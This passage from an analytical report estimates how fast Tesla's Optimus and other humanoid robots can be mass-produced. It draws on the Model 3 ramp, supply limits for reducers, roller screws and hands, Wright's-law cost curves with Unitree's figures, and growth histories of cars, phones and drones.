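Tesla reached its target of 5,000 Model 3 cars a week six months late, and did so for only one week. It first averaged more than 5,000 a week over a full quarter in April to June 2019, when it made about 5,600 a week.

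Much of the delay came from trying to automate too much at once. The battery module line in Nevada didn't work as designed, and Tesla had to rebuild parts of it while people assembled modules by hand. At Fremont, Tesla installed an elaborate network of conveyors to carry parts to the line and then tore it out. One robot struggled to pick up fibreglass mats and place them on battery packs, and engineers later found that the cars didn't need the mats. In April 2018 Musk wrote that "excessive automation at Tesla was a mistake" and that "humans are underrated". Two months later Tesla put up an extra assembly line, with far less automation, in a tent outside the factory. That line built about a fifth of the cars in the week when Tesla finally met its target.

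Tesla may be repeating some of this with Optimus. Its managers want a continuous automated line, and The Information's *Tesla's Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins* lists automated equipment among the current problems. Tesla could again fall back on people for final assembly. Denain and Rivière estimate that each robot takes 8 to 24 hours of factory work, so building 20,000 a week would take between 4,000 and 12,000 workers, which a company of Tesla's size could hire. But people can't cut gears by hand to within a few thousandths of a millimetre, so more workers would not help with the scarcest parts.

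### What the Model 3 implies for Optimus

In August 2017, Tesla in effect allowed six months to go from the first cars to 5,000 a week. It took twice as long to reach that rate for one week, and about three and a half times as long to reach the first quarter that averaged it. If the year Musk allowed for Optimus stretched by the same factors, Tesla would first make 20,000 robots in a week around October 2028 and would sustain that rate from about spring 2030. Those dates are close to Musk's April 2025 forecast of a million robots a year by 2029 or 2030, which looks more realistic than his later forecasts.

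If Tesla reaches 1,000 robots a week at the end of 2026, it would have to double its output every 12 weeks to reach 20,000 a week a year later. It would then build about 330,000 robots in 2027, or about 120,000 if the same increase took two years. Tesla has managed faster growth before, when Model 3 output doubled about every ten weeks in the first half of 2018.

But the Model 3 is a generous comparison for Optimus. Its design was nearly settled when production began, most of its parts had experienced suppliers, and more than 400,000 people had paid deposits. A Model 3 was also ready to use when it left the factory, whereas Optimus still needs software that no one has finished. Musk no longer promises a quick ramp and has said that Optimus will be the hardest product Tesla has ever tried to scale up. On the January 2026 call, executives warned of a stretched-out ramp, according to MarketBeat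 (2026).

Tesla also has less reason to rush Optimus than it had to rush its cars in 2018, when it was short of cash and needed every car it could build. It has no customers waiting for Optimus, and making 20,000 robots a week would be unwise if their hands break. If output is still low at the end of 2027, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether car-making methods have failed or Tesla is waiting for better hands and software.

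The Model 3 was also Tesla's great success. Production of the Cybertruck, Tesla's most recent new passenger model before the Cybercab robotaxi, never came close to its production line's capacity, and Musk now plans to end it because the same effort would produce about five times as many Cybercabs. JPMorgan's forecast of American robot output seems to assume a result closer to the Cybertruck's, since it leaves room for Tesla to build only 15 to 25 percent of the Fremont line's designed output in 2030.

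## The parts that limit output: actuators, reducers, roller screws, hands and sensors

Hands and gears are holding back Optimus, and other humanoid makers need versions of the same parts. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* puts actuators at 40 to 60 percent of the cost of a humanoid's parts and finds that their suppliers are among the least developed. Computing accounts for 10 to 15 percent and batteries for 5 to 10 percent, and robot makers can buy both from industries that already supply electric cars and consumer electronics at high volume.

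### How a rotary joint works

Optimus has 28 actuators in its body. According to published descriptions, half are rotary, which turn, and half are linear, which push and pull. The grinding-machine maker Junker says rotary drives suit hips and shoulders, while linear drives suit arms, legs and fingers.

A rotary joint contains a frameless motor, which comes without a casing or shaft. The robot maker builds the motor's coils and magnets directly into the joint to save weight and space. A reducer slows the motor's rotation and increases the torque, or turning force.

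The most compact type is the strain-wave reducer, also called a harmonic drive. It has a thin steel cup with teeth around the outside, called a flexspline, which sits inside a rigid ring with slightly more teeth. The motor spins an oval plug, the wave generator, inside the cup, pressing the cup's teeth into the ring at two opposite points. Each time the plug goes round, the cup slips back by the difference between the two numbers of teeth. With 200 teeth on the cup and 202 on the ring:

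reduction = 200 ÷ (202 − 200) = 100

A motor turning 3,000 times a minute would therefore turn the joint 30 times a minute, with up to 100 times the torque, minus losses to friction. Khgears, a gear maker promoting a rival design, puts the efficiency of strain-wave reducers below 80 percent, according to DIGITIMES's *Humanoid robot mass production hits a thermal wall*. The lost energy heats the joint, which has little room for cooling. The cup also flexes twice for every turn of the motor, or 360,000 times an hour at this speed, so a tiny flaw in the steel can grow into a crack.

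A planetary reducer is sturdier and easier to make. A central gear turns several others around it, and they run inside a toothed ring. One set of gears usually cuts speed by a factor of ten or less. The teeth have more play between them, so the joint's position is less exact.

Bearings keep the moving parts aligned under load. Encoders measure the angle of the motor and often of the joint itself, and a small circuit board uses their readings to correct the motor's current, often a thousand or more times a second. A joint may also need a brake to keep the arm from dropping when the power fails, as a supplier explained at a Beijing robot conference in August (张佳星, 2026, *人形机器人瞄准百万台产量，关键核心零部件升级迫在眉睫*).

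### How a linear joint works

A linear joint pushes on a limb from the side, much as a muscle pulls on a bone. The same kind of motor turns a screw, and the screw's thread converts the rotation into straight-line force:

force = 2π × torque × efficiency ÷ distance moved per turn

A motor with 2 newton-metres of torque, driving a screw that advances 5 millimetres per turn at 80 percent efficiency, would produce about 2,000 newtons of force, enough to lift 200 kilograms.

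In an ordinary ball screw, steel balls roll between the shaft and the nut, each touching the thread at a small point. A planetary roller screw uses threaded rollers instead, which touch the thread in many more places. It can therefore carry more weight and withstand harder impacts than a ball screw of the same size, which matters most in the legs. Optimus uses an inverted version, with the long thread cut into the inside of the nut, according to *冷成形突破丝杠量产瓶颈 人形机器人降本加速* (2026) on the Chinese financial news site 中财网. Small errors in a thread can cause vibration, loss of accuracy and early wear, according to MTDCNC's *Junker grinding and threading technologies power precision motion in humanoid robotics*.

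### Hands and sensors

McKinsey counts 50 actuators in the latest pair of Optimus hands, almost twice as many as in the rest of the robot. Small motors in the forearm or palm bend the fingers by pulling on cords called tendons or by turning miniature screws. Some of these motors have to be only 6 to 8 millimetres across. The founder of one materials company told the Beijing conference that this size was a challenge for the metal as well as for the manufacturing process.

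Humanoid.guide's *The Humanoid Robot Supply Chain* (2026) estimates that hands account for 17 to 31 percent of a humanoid's parts cost, and prices a pair for Optimus at $9,500. Research-grade hands that used to cost over $100,000 now cost $3,000 to $8,000, and the report forecasts that simple ones will fall below $1,000 by 2029. These will probably not be the kind Tesla is struggling to build, so the $9,500 and sub-$1,000 prices may never apply to the same product.

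Force sensors measure how hard a robot is pushing. The best kind, the six-axis sensor, contains a piece of metal that bends slightly under load, and gauges on the metal measure force along three axes and twist around each. McKinsey found no dominant design for touch sensors, many of which come from start-ups and research groups.

### The slow steps in the factory

Reducers and roller screws begin as steel blanks. A lathe gives each part its rough shape, other machines cut the teeth or threads, and a furnace hardens the steel. Heating distorts the part, so it usually needs grinding to bring it back to size. *Humanoid Robots are Moving Fast. Your Manufacturing Partner Should Too*, from the machine-tool maker EMAG, lists turning, several ways of cutting teeth and several kinds of grinding among the steps for gearbox parts.

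Forming the thin cup and testing the finished gears are the main technical bottlenecks for strain-wave reducers, according to a market study sold by MarketPublishers. The cup, the wave generator, and assembly and testing make up more than 70 percent of the cost. Humanoid.guide reports that one precision grinding machine can finish only six to eight wave generators a day.

Roller screws need even more grinding, because the shaft, the rollers and the nut all have threads. In the inverted design, a small wheel must reach inside a narrow nut and slowly grind a long thread. The maker must then match the rollers almost exactly in size, since one that is slightly too large will carry more than its share of the load. According to 中财网, the best machines for grinding internal threads are scarce and slow to arrive, and customers take a long time to approve the finished screws.

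Humanoid.guide expects thread grinding to limit capacity through 2027 or 2028 and gives lead times of up to 14 months. If those lead times are for grinding machines, a supplier that ordered one today could wait until about February 2028. Chinese screw makers still import most of their key equipment, according to 独角兽早知道's *新剑传动创业板IPO获受理，特斯拉人形机器人一级供应商，具身智能机器人业务同比增长346%* (2026).

Six-axis sensors are hard to produce in volume because each one has to be calibrated. Technicians apply known loads to each sensor in several directions and record how its gauges respond, and McKinsey found that little of this work is automated. A robot with a sensor in each wrist and ankle needs four, so a million such robots would require four million calibrations.

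Assembly is slow too. Chen Xiangbin, who runs the German parts maker Schaeffler's business in China, told the Beijing conference that a single joint still takes dozens of bolts. At 30 bolts per joint, one Optimus body would need 840 bolts.

Wiring can also run short, even though ordinary cable is plentiful. Humanoid.guide says a humanoid's cables must survive more than ten million bends, and it lists them as a confirmed production bottleneck at Tesla and Figure.

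### What a million robots would need

If every rotary joint uses a strain-wave reducer, building a million Optimus robots a year would require 14 million reducers and 14 million roller screws.

| Part | Needed for a million Optimus robots | Leading makers | Output today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strain-wave reducers | 14 million | Harmonic Drive, Leaderdrive, Nidec-Shimpo, Laifual | About 2.3 million a year worldwide |
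| Planetary roller screws | 14 million | SKF, Xinjian | 3,280 from Xinjian in February 2026 |
| Hand actuators | 50 million | No dominant maker | |
| Six-axis force sensors | 4 million, at four per robot | ATI, OnRobot | |

The 2.3 million is a sixth of the 14 million, as reported after Tesla's December meeting. The 2.3 million is consistent with the 2025 market size of $467 million given in MarketPublishers' *Global Harmonic Drive Market Research Report 2026(Status and Outlook)*. Together, the two figures imply an average price of about $200 per drive, so each Optimus would need about $2,800 worth of drives.

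Denain and Rivière's estimate that current reducer output could supply 500,000 humanoids a year seems much more optimistic. At 20 to 40 reducers per robot, that means 10 to 20 million reducers a year. But they counted every suitable type of reducer, and strain-wave models are probably a small part of that total. A robot designed around other types could therefore reach high volumes sooner than Optimus.

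Japan's Harmonic Drive has about half of the strain-wave market, and Chinese makers, whose costs are 30 to 70 percent lower, have 42 percent, according to Humanoid.guide. The largest Chinese maker, Leaderdrive, can make over 500,000 strain-wave gearboxes a year, according to the trade show Automate (*Leader Harmonious Drive Systems Co. Ltd*), and supplies AgiBot and UBTech (Humanoid.guide, *Leaderdrive harmonic reducers surge as humanoid demand lifts shares*). GearKo says it has raised its capacity for planetary and strain-wave gearboxes from 400,000 to one million a year. Even if GearKo made only strain-wave gearboxes, it and Leaderdrive together could supply just 11 percent of the 14 million. Laifual Drive has made a little over a million in total. Tesla has also been looking for suppliers in Taiwan, and *Tesla's Optimus Humanoid Robot Mass Production Nears As Taiwanese Suppliers Gear Up*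 (Zafar, 2026) names Mirle Automation and Asia Optical as likely ones.

Factory robots will still need their usual 2.3 million reducers, so world output would have to rise about sevenfold to supply a million Optimus robots as well.

| Yearly growth in output | Basis for the rate | Years to grow sevenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | MarketPublishers' forecast for the strain-wave market | 8.8 |
| 47% | Leaderdrive's revenue growth in 2025 | 5.1 |
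| 100% | Output doubles every year | 2.8 |

These rates come from a market without firm orders for a million robots. With such orders, suppliers could build many lines at once, but the number they would need is very uncertain. The study that identifies the cup as a bottleneck puts a typical automated line's output at 15,000 to 30,000 reducers a year, so 14 million would take roughly 470 to 930 lines. MarketPublishers' *Global Humanoid Robot Harmonic Reducers Market 2026* gives a theoretical output of 100,000 to 200,000 for one advanced line, which would reduce the number to between 70 and 140.

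The estimate that one grinding machine can finish six to eight wave generators a day supports the more pessimistic answer. At that rate, with 300 working days a year, the industry would need 5,800 to 7,800 grinding machines for that part alone. An advanced line must therefore have dozens of grinders or use a faster process.

Roller screws are further behind. Xinjian, a Hangzhou company that investors widely believe supplies Tesla, can make 1.5 million screws and actuator assemblies a year and made 1.09 million in 2025, according to 上海证券报's *机器人产品营收暴涨！T链龙头业绩曝光* (2026). They sold for an average of about 100 yuan ($15), so most were probably simple car parts. The 3,280 screws it shipped in February would equip 234 robots, or about 58 a week, which is close to the few dozen a week that Tesla was reportedly building in the spring.

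At February's rate, Xinjian would ship about 39,000 screws a year. To supply a million robots by itself, it would have to double that output eight or nine times. It has begun building a much larger plant, whose name includes the figure one million. The plant could meet that demand if the figure refers to screws for a million robots, but a million screws would be enough for about 71,000 robots.

中财网 reported in October that Chinese competitors are mostly still having samples tested and have trouble keeping quality consistent across large batches. The site values the 14 screws in one Optimus at 7,000 to 28,000 yuan, or about 500 to 2,000 yuan ($75 to $300) each. Those figures may be closer to the price at high volume than to what Tesla pays now. Humanoid.guide estimates that screws make up a fifth of a humanoid's parts cost and that the parts of an Optimus cost $46,000, so each screw would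 cost about $660.

Tesla therefore looks very unlikely to make a million Optimus robots in 2028, because many of the grinding machines would not arrive until that year. Reaching a million looks possible by 2030 or 2031 if Tesla places firm orders in 2027 and suppliers roughly double their output each year.

### Designs that avoid the scarce parts

Unitree uses quasi-direct-drive joints, which combine a large, flat motor with a low-ratio planetary reducer. These joints don't need strain-wave gears or roller screws. They also withstand falls well, and because the gear ratio is low, a push on the limb registers at the motor.

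The low gear ratio of quasi-direct drive requires a bigger, hotter motor. To deliver 80 newton-metres at the joint, a motor behind a 100-to-1 strain-wave reducer with 80 percent efficiency needs one newton-metre of torque. With a 10-to-1 planetary reducer at 95 percent, it needs about 8.4. The heat in a motor's coils rises with the square of torque, so the same motor would give off about 70 times as much. A larger motor reduces the heat but uses more copper and magnet material. Quasi-direct drive therefore suits small robots that carry little, like most of Unitree's, better than full-size robots that lift boxes all day.

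Many makers already use few strain-wave gears. MarketPublishers estimates that humanoid makers used fewer than 100,000 of them in 2025, when they shipped about 16,000 robots, or at most about six per robot. The 55,000 humanoids shipped so far are therefore weak evidence that suppliers could support the same number of robots built like Optimus.

A robot maker can also keep its design and change how suppliers make the parts. Schaeffler plans to form strain-wave gears by pressing the metal into shape instead of cutting it away. It has finished validation tests and will start large-scale production in Germany in 2027, according to Humanoid.guide's *Schaeffler targets 2027 for humanoid gearbox production*. The Robot Report says Schaeffler considers machining a possible major bottleneck for humanoids, though Schaeffler has a commercial interest in this view because it is selling the alternative.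 Forming is fast once the tools exist, but each change to the gear requires new tools.

Cold forming does the same for screws. It wastes less steel and takes less time than grinding, but the threads are less precise, so manufacturers would still have to grind the most important surfaces. Manufacturers could also cut hardened steel on a lathe. Researchers at Xiangtan University have studied this for ball screws, according to Global Times' *Chinese scientists achieve major breakthrough in precision machining research* (2026), but their work provides only a theoretical basis, and the process is still some way from use in production.

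MarketPublishers' *Global Humanoid Robot Roller Screw Supply, Demand and Key Producers, 2026-2032* suggests that ball screws could replace roller screws in joints that carry little weight. If half of Optimus's linear joints could use ball screws, the same supply of roller screws would equip twice as many robots. The legs would probably still need roller screws, which are stronger. Replacing every linear joint with a rotary one would remove the need for roller screws, but the robot might then need 28 reducers instead of 14.

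Khgears says its new gearbox can reach almost 95 percent efficiency, which would cut the energy lost as heat to about a quarter. It planned to send samples to a Chinese humanoid maker in the third quarter of 2026, so the gearbox is at least a year or two away from being used in large numbers.

Simpler hands would save the most parts. Two single-motor grippers would replace 50 hand actuators, but the robot would lose the ability to do most jobs that need fingers. As a compromise, one motor can bend several joints in a hand. Such a hand can close around a box or a bottle, but it can't move each finger well enough to fasten a button.

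Finally, robot makers can produce the parts themselves. Tesla designs its own motors and gearboxes, and Agility began with standard motors for Digit but had to modify them heavily. McKinsey thinks most companies do this because no supplier offers what they need. They control the design and can change it quickly, but each must pay for its own tools and engineers, and none gets the savings of a supplier that serves the whole industry. A company that makes its own screws must also wait for the same grinding machines as everyone else.

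### Do suppliers believe the robot makers?

Xinjian wants to raise 2.82 billion yuan (about $415 million) on the stock market, mainly for the new screw plant. That is 91 times its 2025 revenue from robots, which was 31 million yuan, or 8 percent of its total revenue. Its robot revenue had grown by 346 percent in a year, though, and a supplier that waited for a million orders before building would be too late to fill them. New shareholders would bear most of the risk, and the company warns them in its prospectus that the timing of rapid growth is uncertain.

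Other plans look more cautious. Wuzhou Xinchun, another parts maker, proposed raising up to one billion yuan, mostly for a plant to make robot and car parts. It expected an annual return of 12.27 percent and to recover its investment in 6.6 years, according to a 2025 letter from its auditor. That is an ordinary return for a factory, and a company expecting a severe shortage would probably forecast a higher one.

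The Shanghai stock exchange is sceptical as well, and asked Fuda, a car-parts maker that wants to build a precision-reducer plant, how it would sell the output. According to Fuda's reply (2026), its earlier plant for electric-car gears opened in July 2024 and lost money in both 2024 and 2025. Fuda assumes that a new car-gear plant will sell 300,000 sets in its first year and reach the full million only in its fifth. Car gears are an established product, so a new reducer plant could easily take as long.

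Leaderdrive has the best evidence of real demand. It reported in its July reply to the same exchange (绿的谐波, 2026) that revenue rose 47 percent in 2025 to 571 million yuan, and another 43 percent in the first quarter of 2026. But customers' advance payments fell 71 percent to 3.3 million yuan, about two days' sales. Robot makers were clearly not paying Leaderdrive much to reserve future capacity, though this doesn't show that orders are weak, because large buyers often pay only after delivery. Leaderdrive plans to list in Hong Kong to raise more money for expansion, according to Gasgoo's *Leaderdrive Plans Hong Kong IPO*.

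Forecasts for the parts market are also below the makers' targets. Frost & Sullivan expects China's sales of joint modules for humanoids and similar robots to grow from 1.18 billion yuan in 2025 to 14.03 billion in 2030, according to *Industry Overview*, a chapter of a draft Hong Kong listing document. At 1,000 yuan per joint, the 2030 total would buy 14 million joints, enough for 500,000 robots with 28 joints each. The forecast may leave out joints that robot makers build for themselves.

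MarketPublishers' study of humanoid reducers calls the current expansion a strategic bet and describes demand, not capacity, as the main problem today. That fits the sales figures, but it could change quickly if one customer began ordering parts for a million robots. McKinsey expects suppliers to invest on a large scale once they have predictable orders for several years, stable designs and common standards for how parts fit together. Tesla's suppliers may soon have a stable design, since Xinjian told its stock exchange in October that the design of Tesla's robot was nearly final, according to RFID世界网's *曝特斯拉人形机器人将量产* (2026).

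## How fast the cost of a robot falls as output grows

Most forecasts of very large robot sales assume that robots will become much cheaper. Forecasters usually estimate how much cheaper with Wright's law, named after the engineer Theodore Wright, who noticed in the 1930s that aircraft became cheaper by a fairly steady percentage each time the total number built doubled.

### Wright's law and Todd's estimate

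The law has two parts:

cost of the nth robot = cost of the first robot × n^(−b)

learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b)

Here n is the total number of robots built so far, and b sets how steeply the cost falls. If b is 0.32, each doubling of n cuts the cost by 20 percent, a figure called the learning rate. Going from one million robots to two million cuts the cost by the same percentage as going from 1,000 to 2,000, but requires building a thousand times as many robots.

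Todd applied this to a robot that cost about $100,000 when makers were building perhaps 10,000 a year. If output grew a thousandfold, or by about ten doublings, a 20 percent learning rate would give:

$100,000 × 0.8^10 = about $10,700

Todd took the 20 percent from solar panels and noted that estimates for other industries run from 5 to 40 percent.

| Learning rate | Cost after ten doublings |
|---|---|
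| 5% | $59,900 |
| 10% | $34,900 |
| 20% | $10,700 |
| 30% | $2,800 |
| 40% | $600 |

The answers differ by a factor of 100, so the choice of learning rate matters more than anything else in the calculation.

Todd also argued that the cost could eventually fall much further. A car costs around $10,000 to make, and a humanoid uses about a tenth as much material, which suggests a cost of about $1,000. Todd doubled this to $2,000 in case the parts for fine movement stay hard to make.

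These costs matter for output because they determine how many customers would want a robot. Todd calculated that a $10,000 robot working around the clock for three years would cost about 40 cents an hour. Maintenance would roughly double that, and electricity would add three cents. If the robot worked only 40 hours a week, the hardware would cost about four times as much per hour, still far below most wages in rich countries. But few robots have worked long enough to show that three years of continuous use is realistic.

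### Why one learning rate doesn't fit the whole robot

A humanoid's joints, which account for about half the cost of its parts, are most like those of industrial robots. Its battery resembles an electric car's, its cameras and computer resemble a phone's, and its moulded covers resemble car parts. Solar panels are a poor model for how a humanoid's cost will fall, because a panel has no moving parts and a factory makes the same flat product over and over.

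Many of these parts have also been made for years, so their cumulative output doubles much more slowly than the robots' does. If manufacturers have made 14 million strain-wave reducers so far, the next 14 million, enough for a million Optimus robots, would be only one doubling, and a 20 percent learning rate would make them 20 percent cheaper. Over the same period, the total number of humanoids made worldwide would grow from about 70,000 at the end of 2026 to more than a million, which is nearly four doublings. Applying the 20 percent rate to each of those doublings would give a cost reduction of nearly 60 percent, which is too optimistic for the reducers. The overestimate would be even larger for cameras and batteries, because robots will add very little to the number already made.

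New parts, such as dexterous hands and touch sensors, could become cheaper quickly. Few exist, so building the first million robots would double the total number of these parts ever made many times over.

### Unitree's prices and costs

Unitree is the best test so far because its prospectus gives prices and gross margins (the share of the price left after production costs). The 2025 figures below are from 钛媒体's *宇树科技IPO，五个关键判断*.

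| Year | Average humanoid price | Gross margin | Cost per robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 593,400 yuan | 87.7% | 73,200 yuan |
| 2024 | 260,700 yuan | 68.4% | 82,300 yuan |
| 2025 | 166,400 yuan | 63.2% | 61,300 yuan |

Unitree's cumulative sales rose from 5 robots to about 5,630, just over ten doublings, while the price fell by 72 percent, or about 12 percent per doubling. The cost of making each robot fell by only 16 percent, or 1.7 percent per doubling, so most of the price cut came out of Unitree's profit margin.

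Neither percentage is a good measure of learning. Unitree sold its first five humanoids, all full-size H1s, when buyers had almost no alternatives, and the company considers that year's margin not comparable with later ones. It added the cheaper, medium-sized G1 in 2024 and the compact R1 in 2025, so the average price would have fallen even if no model had become cheaper.

Unitree's first humanoids cost little to make partly because the company had already made thousands of robot dogs. The two kinds of robot share joint designs, battery management and software. Yicai reported that Unitree began the H1 project in February 2023 with three full-time developers and showed the robot in August. A start-up with no earlier product would have begun with much higher costs, which might then have fallen faster.

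Different ways of counting give very different learning rates from the same accounts.

| What falls | Cumulative output counted | Fall per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Price, 2023 to 2025 | Humanoids | 12% |
| Cost, 2023 to 2025 | Humanoids | 1.7% |
| Cost, 2024 to 2025 | Humanoids | 7.5% |
| Cost, 2024 to 2025 | Humanoids, and robot dogs sold since 2022 | 16% |
| Cost plus development, 2023 to September 2025 | Humanoids | 23.5% |

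The last row adds Unitree's spending on developing two-legged robots. In 2023 it spent about 4.35 million yuan and sold five robots, or 870,000 yuan per robot. In the first nine months of 2025 it spent about 33 million yuan and sold 3,551, or 9,300 yuan per robot. Higher volume clearly made humanoids cheaper to supply, but mostly by spreading the cost of development over more robots. Further growth can save little more this way, because 9,300 yuan is already a small part of the total cost per robot.

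The robot dogs are a better guide to manufacturing cost. According to 虎嗅's *宇树科技IPO过会，哪些大佬赢麻了？* (2026), the cost of one fell from 22,300 yuan in 2022 to 12,100 in the first nine months of 2025. Counting only sales from 2022 onwards, the cost fell about 15 percent with each doubling of cumulative sales. The true rate is probably higher, because including dogs sold before 2022 would reduce the number of doublings. Yicai gives 15 to 25 percent as the normal range for Wright's law.

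The mix of models affects the result here too. *宇树的610亿发行市值，多少属于机器人，多少属于人形故事* (陈, 2026) reports sales of 23,037 robot dogs and revenue of 698 million yuan for 2025. At the margin 钛媒体 gives, the dogs cost an average of about 13,100 yuan each to make that year, so those sold in the last quarter must have cost about 16,700 yuan, 38 percent more than those sold earlier in the year. It is more likely that Unitree sold a larger share of its big industrial models in that quarter than that dogs became so much harder to make. Some customers buy mainly at the end of their budget year. Using the full-year figure lowers the learning rate from 15 percent to 13.

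### Volume or design?

Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, has called the belief that volume alone brings costs down "pure illusion". Wang thinks engineers have to design a product to be cheap, and mass production can then lower its cost further.

Higher sales volume cannot explain most of the fall in the price of Unitree's robot dogs. The company's first commercial dog cost $45,000 in 2018, and the cheapest version of a later model cost $2,700 in 2021, according to *SemiAnalysis深度研报：宇树将主导全球机器人产业*, 龙's account of a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Yet Unitree was still selling only about 2,400 dogs a year in 2022. It has sold more than 35,000 since then, but its cheapest dog still costs $1,600 to $2,800, depending on the version and country.

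The G1's price has also fallen. It launched at 99,000 yuan in May 2024 and now starts at 85,000, according to Gasgoo, a 14 percent cut over a period in which Unitree built thousands of robots. The compact R1 Air, a new design, costs 29,900 yuan (about $4,400). Prices for better-equipped versions have fallen faster. SemiAnalysis estimates that an advanced G1 sold abroad dropped from over $50,000 to $27,300 in 12 to 18 months.

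Wright's law doesn't separate these causes. Companies usually redesign a product as they sell more of it, so the learning rate includes savings from better designs. The difference matters for a forecast because Unitree got much of its saving by making robots smaller and avoiding expensive parts such as roller screws, which a maker of full-size robots for heavy work can only partly copy.

### What robots cost to make now

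Published estimates differ by a factor of about ten, mainly because they describe different machines.

| Robot | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced Unitree G1 | $8,976 | Parts, according to SemiAnalysis |
| Average Unitree humanoid, 2025 | About $9,000 | Parts, labour and factory overheads |
| XPeng IRON | About $22,000 | Production cost implied by its planned price and margin |
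| Chinese-made humanoid, 2025 | $35,000 | Parts, according to Bank of America |
| Chinese-made humanoid, 2030 | Under $17,000 | Parts, according to Bank of America |
| Tesla Optimus | $46,000 | Parts, according to Humanoid.guide |
| Western robots in pilot use | $90,000–100,000 | Production cost, according to Bank of America |

SemiAnalysis's estimate looks sound, since it is very close to the cost in Unitree's accounts. However, the estimate is for a G1 with 29 joints, while the cost in the accounts is an average across models from the R1 to full-size robots.

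Bank of America's figures, which Lichtenberg reported, imply a learning rate of about 10 percent, half of Todd's. If shipments grew as the bank expects, the world total would rise from about 20,000 robots at the end of 2025 to about 2.4 million at the end of 2030, or nearly seven doublings. A learning rate of about 10 percent would halve the cost over that range.

Morgan Stanley is even more cautious. It expects the price in rich countries to fall from $200,000 to $50,000 while the world total grows from about 2,000 robots to a billion. That is 19 doublings, so the price falls by about 7 percent with each one. At Todd's 20 percent, the $200,000 robot would end up costing less than $3,000. Goldman Sachs reported in early 2024 that component costs had fallen 40 percent, but very few humanoids existed then, so better designs and new suppliers probably explain most of that fall.

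Makers' prices vary even more than costs. Unitree's cheapest humanoid sells for about a tenth of what XPeng plans to charge for IRON. 1X rents out a household humanoid for $499 a month, or about $18,000 over three years. Agility has multi-year orders worth more than $300 million for about 1,000 of its next Digit robots, according to 陈. That is over $300,000 each, although the price presumably includes software and support.

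Prices could keep falling for a while even if costs stopped falling. In 2025, Unitree's average humanoid sold for 2.7 times what it cost to make, and competitors are likely to reduce that margin. Unitree warned in its listing announcement that weaker demand for rental robots could set off a price war and that its margins might not last. But it has less profit to give up than a year ago, because much higher spending on research and marketing cut its adjusted profit by 53 percent in the first quarter of 2026, even though revenue rose by 68 percent.

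### What sets the floor

A cost curve with no lower limit eventually puts the cost of a robot below that of its raw materials. Suppose that $5,000 of a $35,000 robot pays for steel, copper, magnets and other materials whose prices don't depend on how many robots are made. If the other $30,000 falls by 20 percent with each doubling, it would shrink to about $3,200 after ten doublings, and the robot would cost about $8,200. Applying the curve to the whole robot would give about $3,800, which is less than the materials alone cost.

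According to Unitree's accounts, materials and bought-in parts made up 82 percent of its production costs across all products in 2025. Factory labour made up only 8 percent, down from 14 percent in 2023, so even eliminating it would save little. Larger savings would have to come from suppliers or from designs with fewer and simpler parts. Unitree already makes its own motors and reducers, so it keeps much of the profit that other makers pay to suppliers. But it spent only 50 million yuan on buildings and equipment in 2025, about 3 percent of its revenue, so moulds and automated lines could still lower its costs.

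Precision parts are the main obstacle to Todd's $2,000 robot. The 28 strain-wave reducers and roller screws in one Optimus would cost between $3,850 and $7,000 in total, at about $200 per reducer and $75 to $300 per screw. A small robot with planetary gears avoids most of this expense. The R1 Air's price shows that $2,000 is not a ridiculous target for a machine that carries very little, but it looks far too low for a robot that lifts boxes all day.

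Testing is also hard to eliminate. Every robot needs its joints and sensors calibrated, and some robots will fail their tests. At Figure, technicians may have to examine up to one robot in five after its first attempt at the final test. Automation can shorten the tests, and better parts can reduce the failures.

Warranty costs could be larger than testing costs. A pair of Optimus hands costs an estimated $9,500, nearly as much as the whole robot in Todd's ten-doubling estimate. Replacing them once under warranty would wipe out most of what Tesla had saved by making the rest of the robot cheaply. Stronger parts can reduce warranty claims, but they usually cost more.

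### From a volume to a date

A cost curve relates cost to the total number of robots built, so when a given cost is reached depends on how fast output grows. From about 70,000 humanoids at the end of 2026, ten doublings would bring the total to roughly 72 million. Reaching that total would take a little over nine years if yearly output doubled every year from about 54,000, and about 22 years if it grew by 30 percent a year. With a 20 percent learning rate, the cost would fall to the same level in both cases, but more than twelve years later under the slower growth.

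Customers also have to buy the expensive robots before anyone can make the cheap ones. With a starting cost of $35,000, making the 72 million robots would cost about $390 billion in total at a 20 percent learning rate, or about $1 trillion at a 10 percent rate. IDC estimated the industry's 2025 revenue at about $440 million. Investors could pay for part of the difference by covering makers' losses, but probably only while they expect much larger sales to follow. UBTech, for example, lost 715 million yuan (about $105 million) in 2025, excluding one-off items, according to 陈.

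For output up to 2030, a learning rate of 10 to 15 percent seems the most reasonable assumption. It fits Unitree's robot dogs and Bank of America's forecast, and it allows for mature parts whose cost will not fall as fast as robot output grows. At the volumes Bank of America forecasts, this rate would cut the cost of the parts for a $35,000 humanoid to between $11,000 and $17,000. If makers sold a tenth as many robots, the same parts would cost about $20,000 to $24,000.

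## How fast cars, phones, electric vehicles and drones grew, and what those rates would mean for robots

Robots will become cheap sooner if output grows quickly, and the history of other products gives some idea of how quickly it can grow. The table shows the first year in which each product's yearly output or sales passed a milestone, with the years since the previous milestone in brackets. A blank means the product passed that milestone before the available figures begin.

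| Product | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cars, all makers | 1903 | 1909 (6) | 1916 (7) | Never | |
| Ford cars, US | 1907 | 1912 (5) | 1922 (10) | Never | |
| Smartphones | | | By 2002 | 2003 | 2007 or 2008 (4–5) |
| Android phones | | | 2009 | 2010 (1) | 2011 (1) |
| Electric cars, world | By 2011 | 2012 | 2017 (5) | 2022 (5) | Not yet |
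| Tesla cars | 2013 | 2017 (4) | 2022 (5) | Not yet | |
| BYD electric cars | 2014 | About 2016 (2) | 2022 (6) | Not yet | |
| Ukrainian military drones | 2023 | 2023 (under 1) | 2024 (1) | Not by 2025 | |
| Industrial robots | | About 2000 | Not yet | | |

The figures for American cars come from Cain's *Motor-vehicle factory sales, by vehicle type*, and those for Ford come from The Henry Ford's *Research Guide*. Electric cars here include plug-in hybrids. Their sales rose from 45,000 in 2011 to 113,000 in 2012, according to the International Energy Agency's *Global EV Outlook* (2013). Sales then took five years to reach a million and another five to reach ten million, according to the agency's *Global EV Outlook 2023* (2023). Tenfold growth in five years is 58 percent a year.

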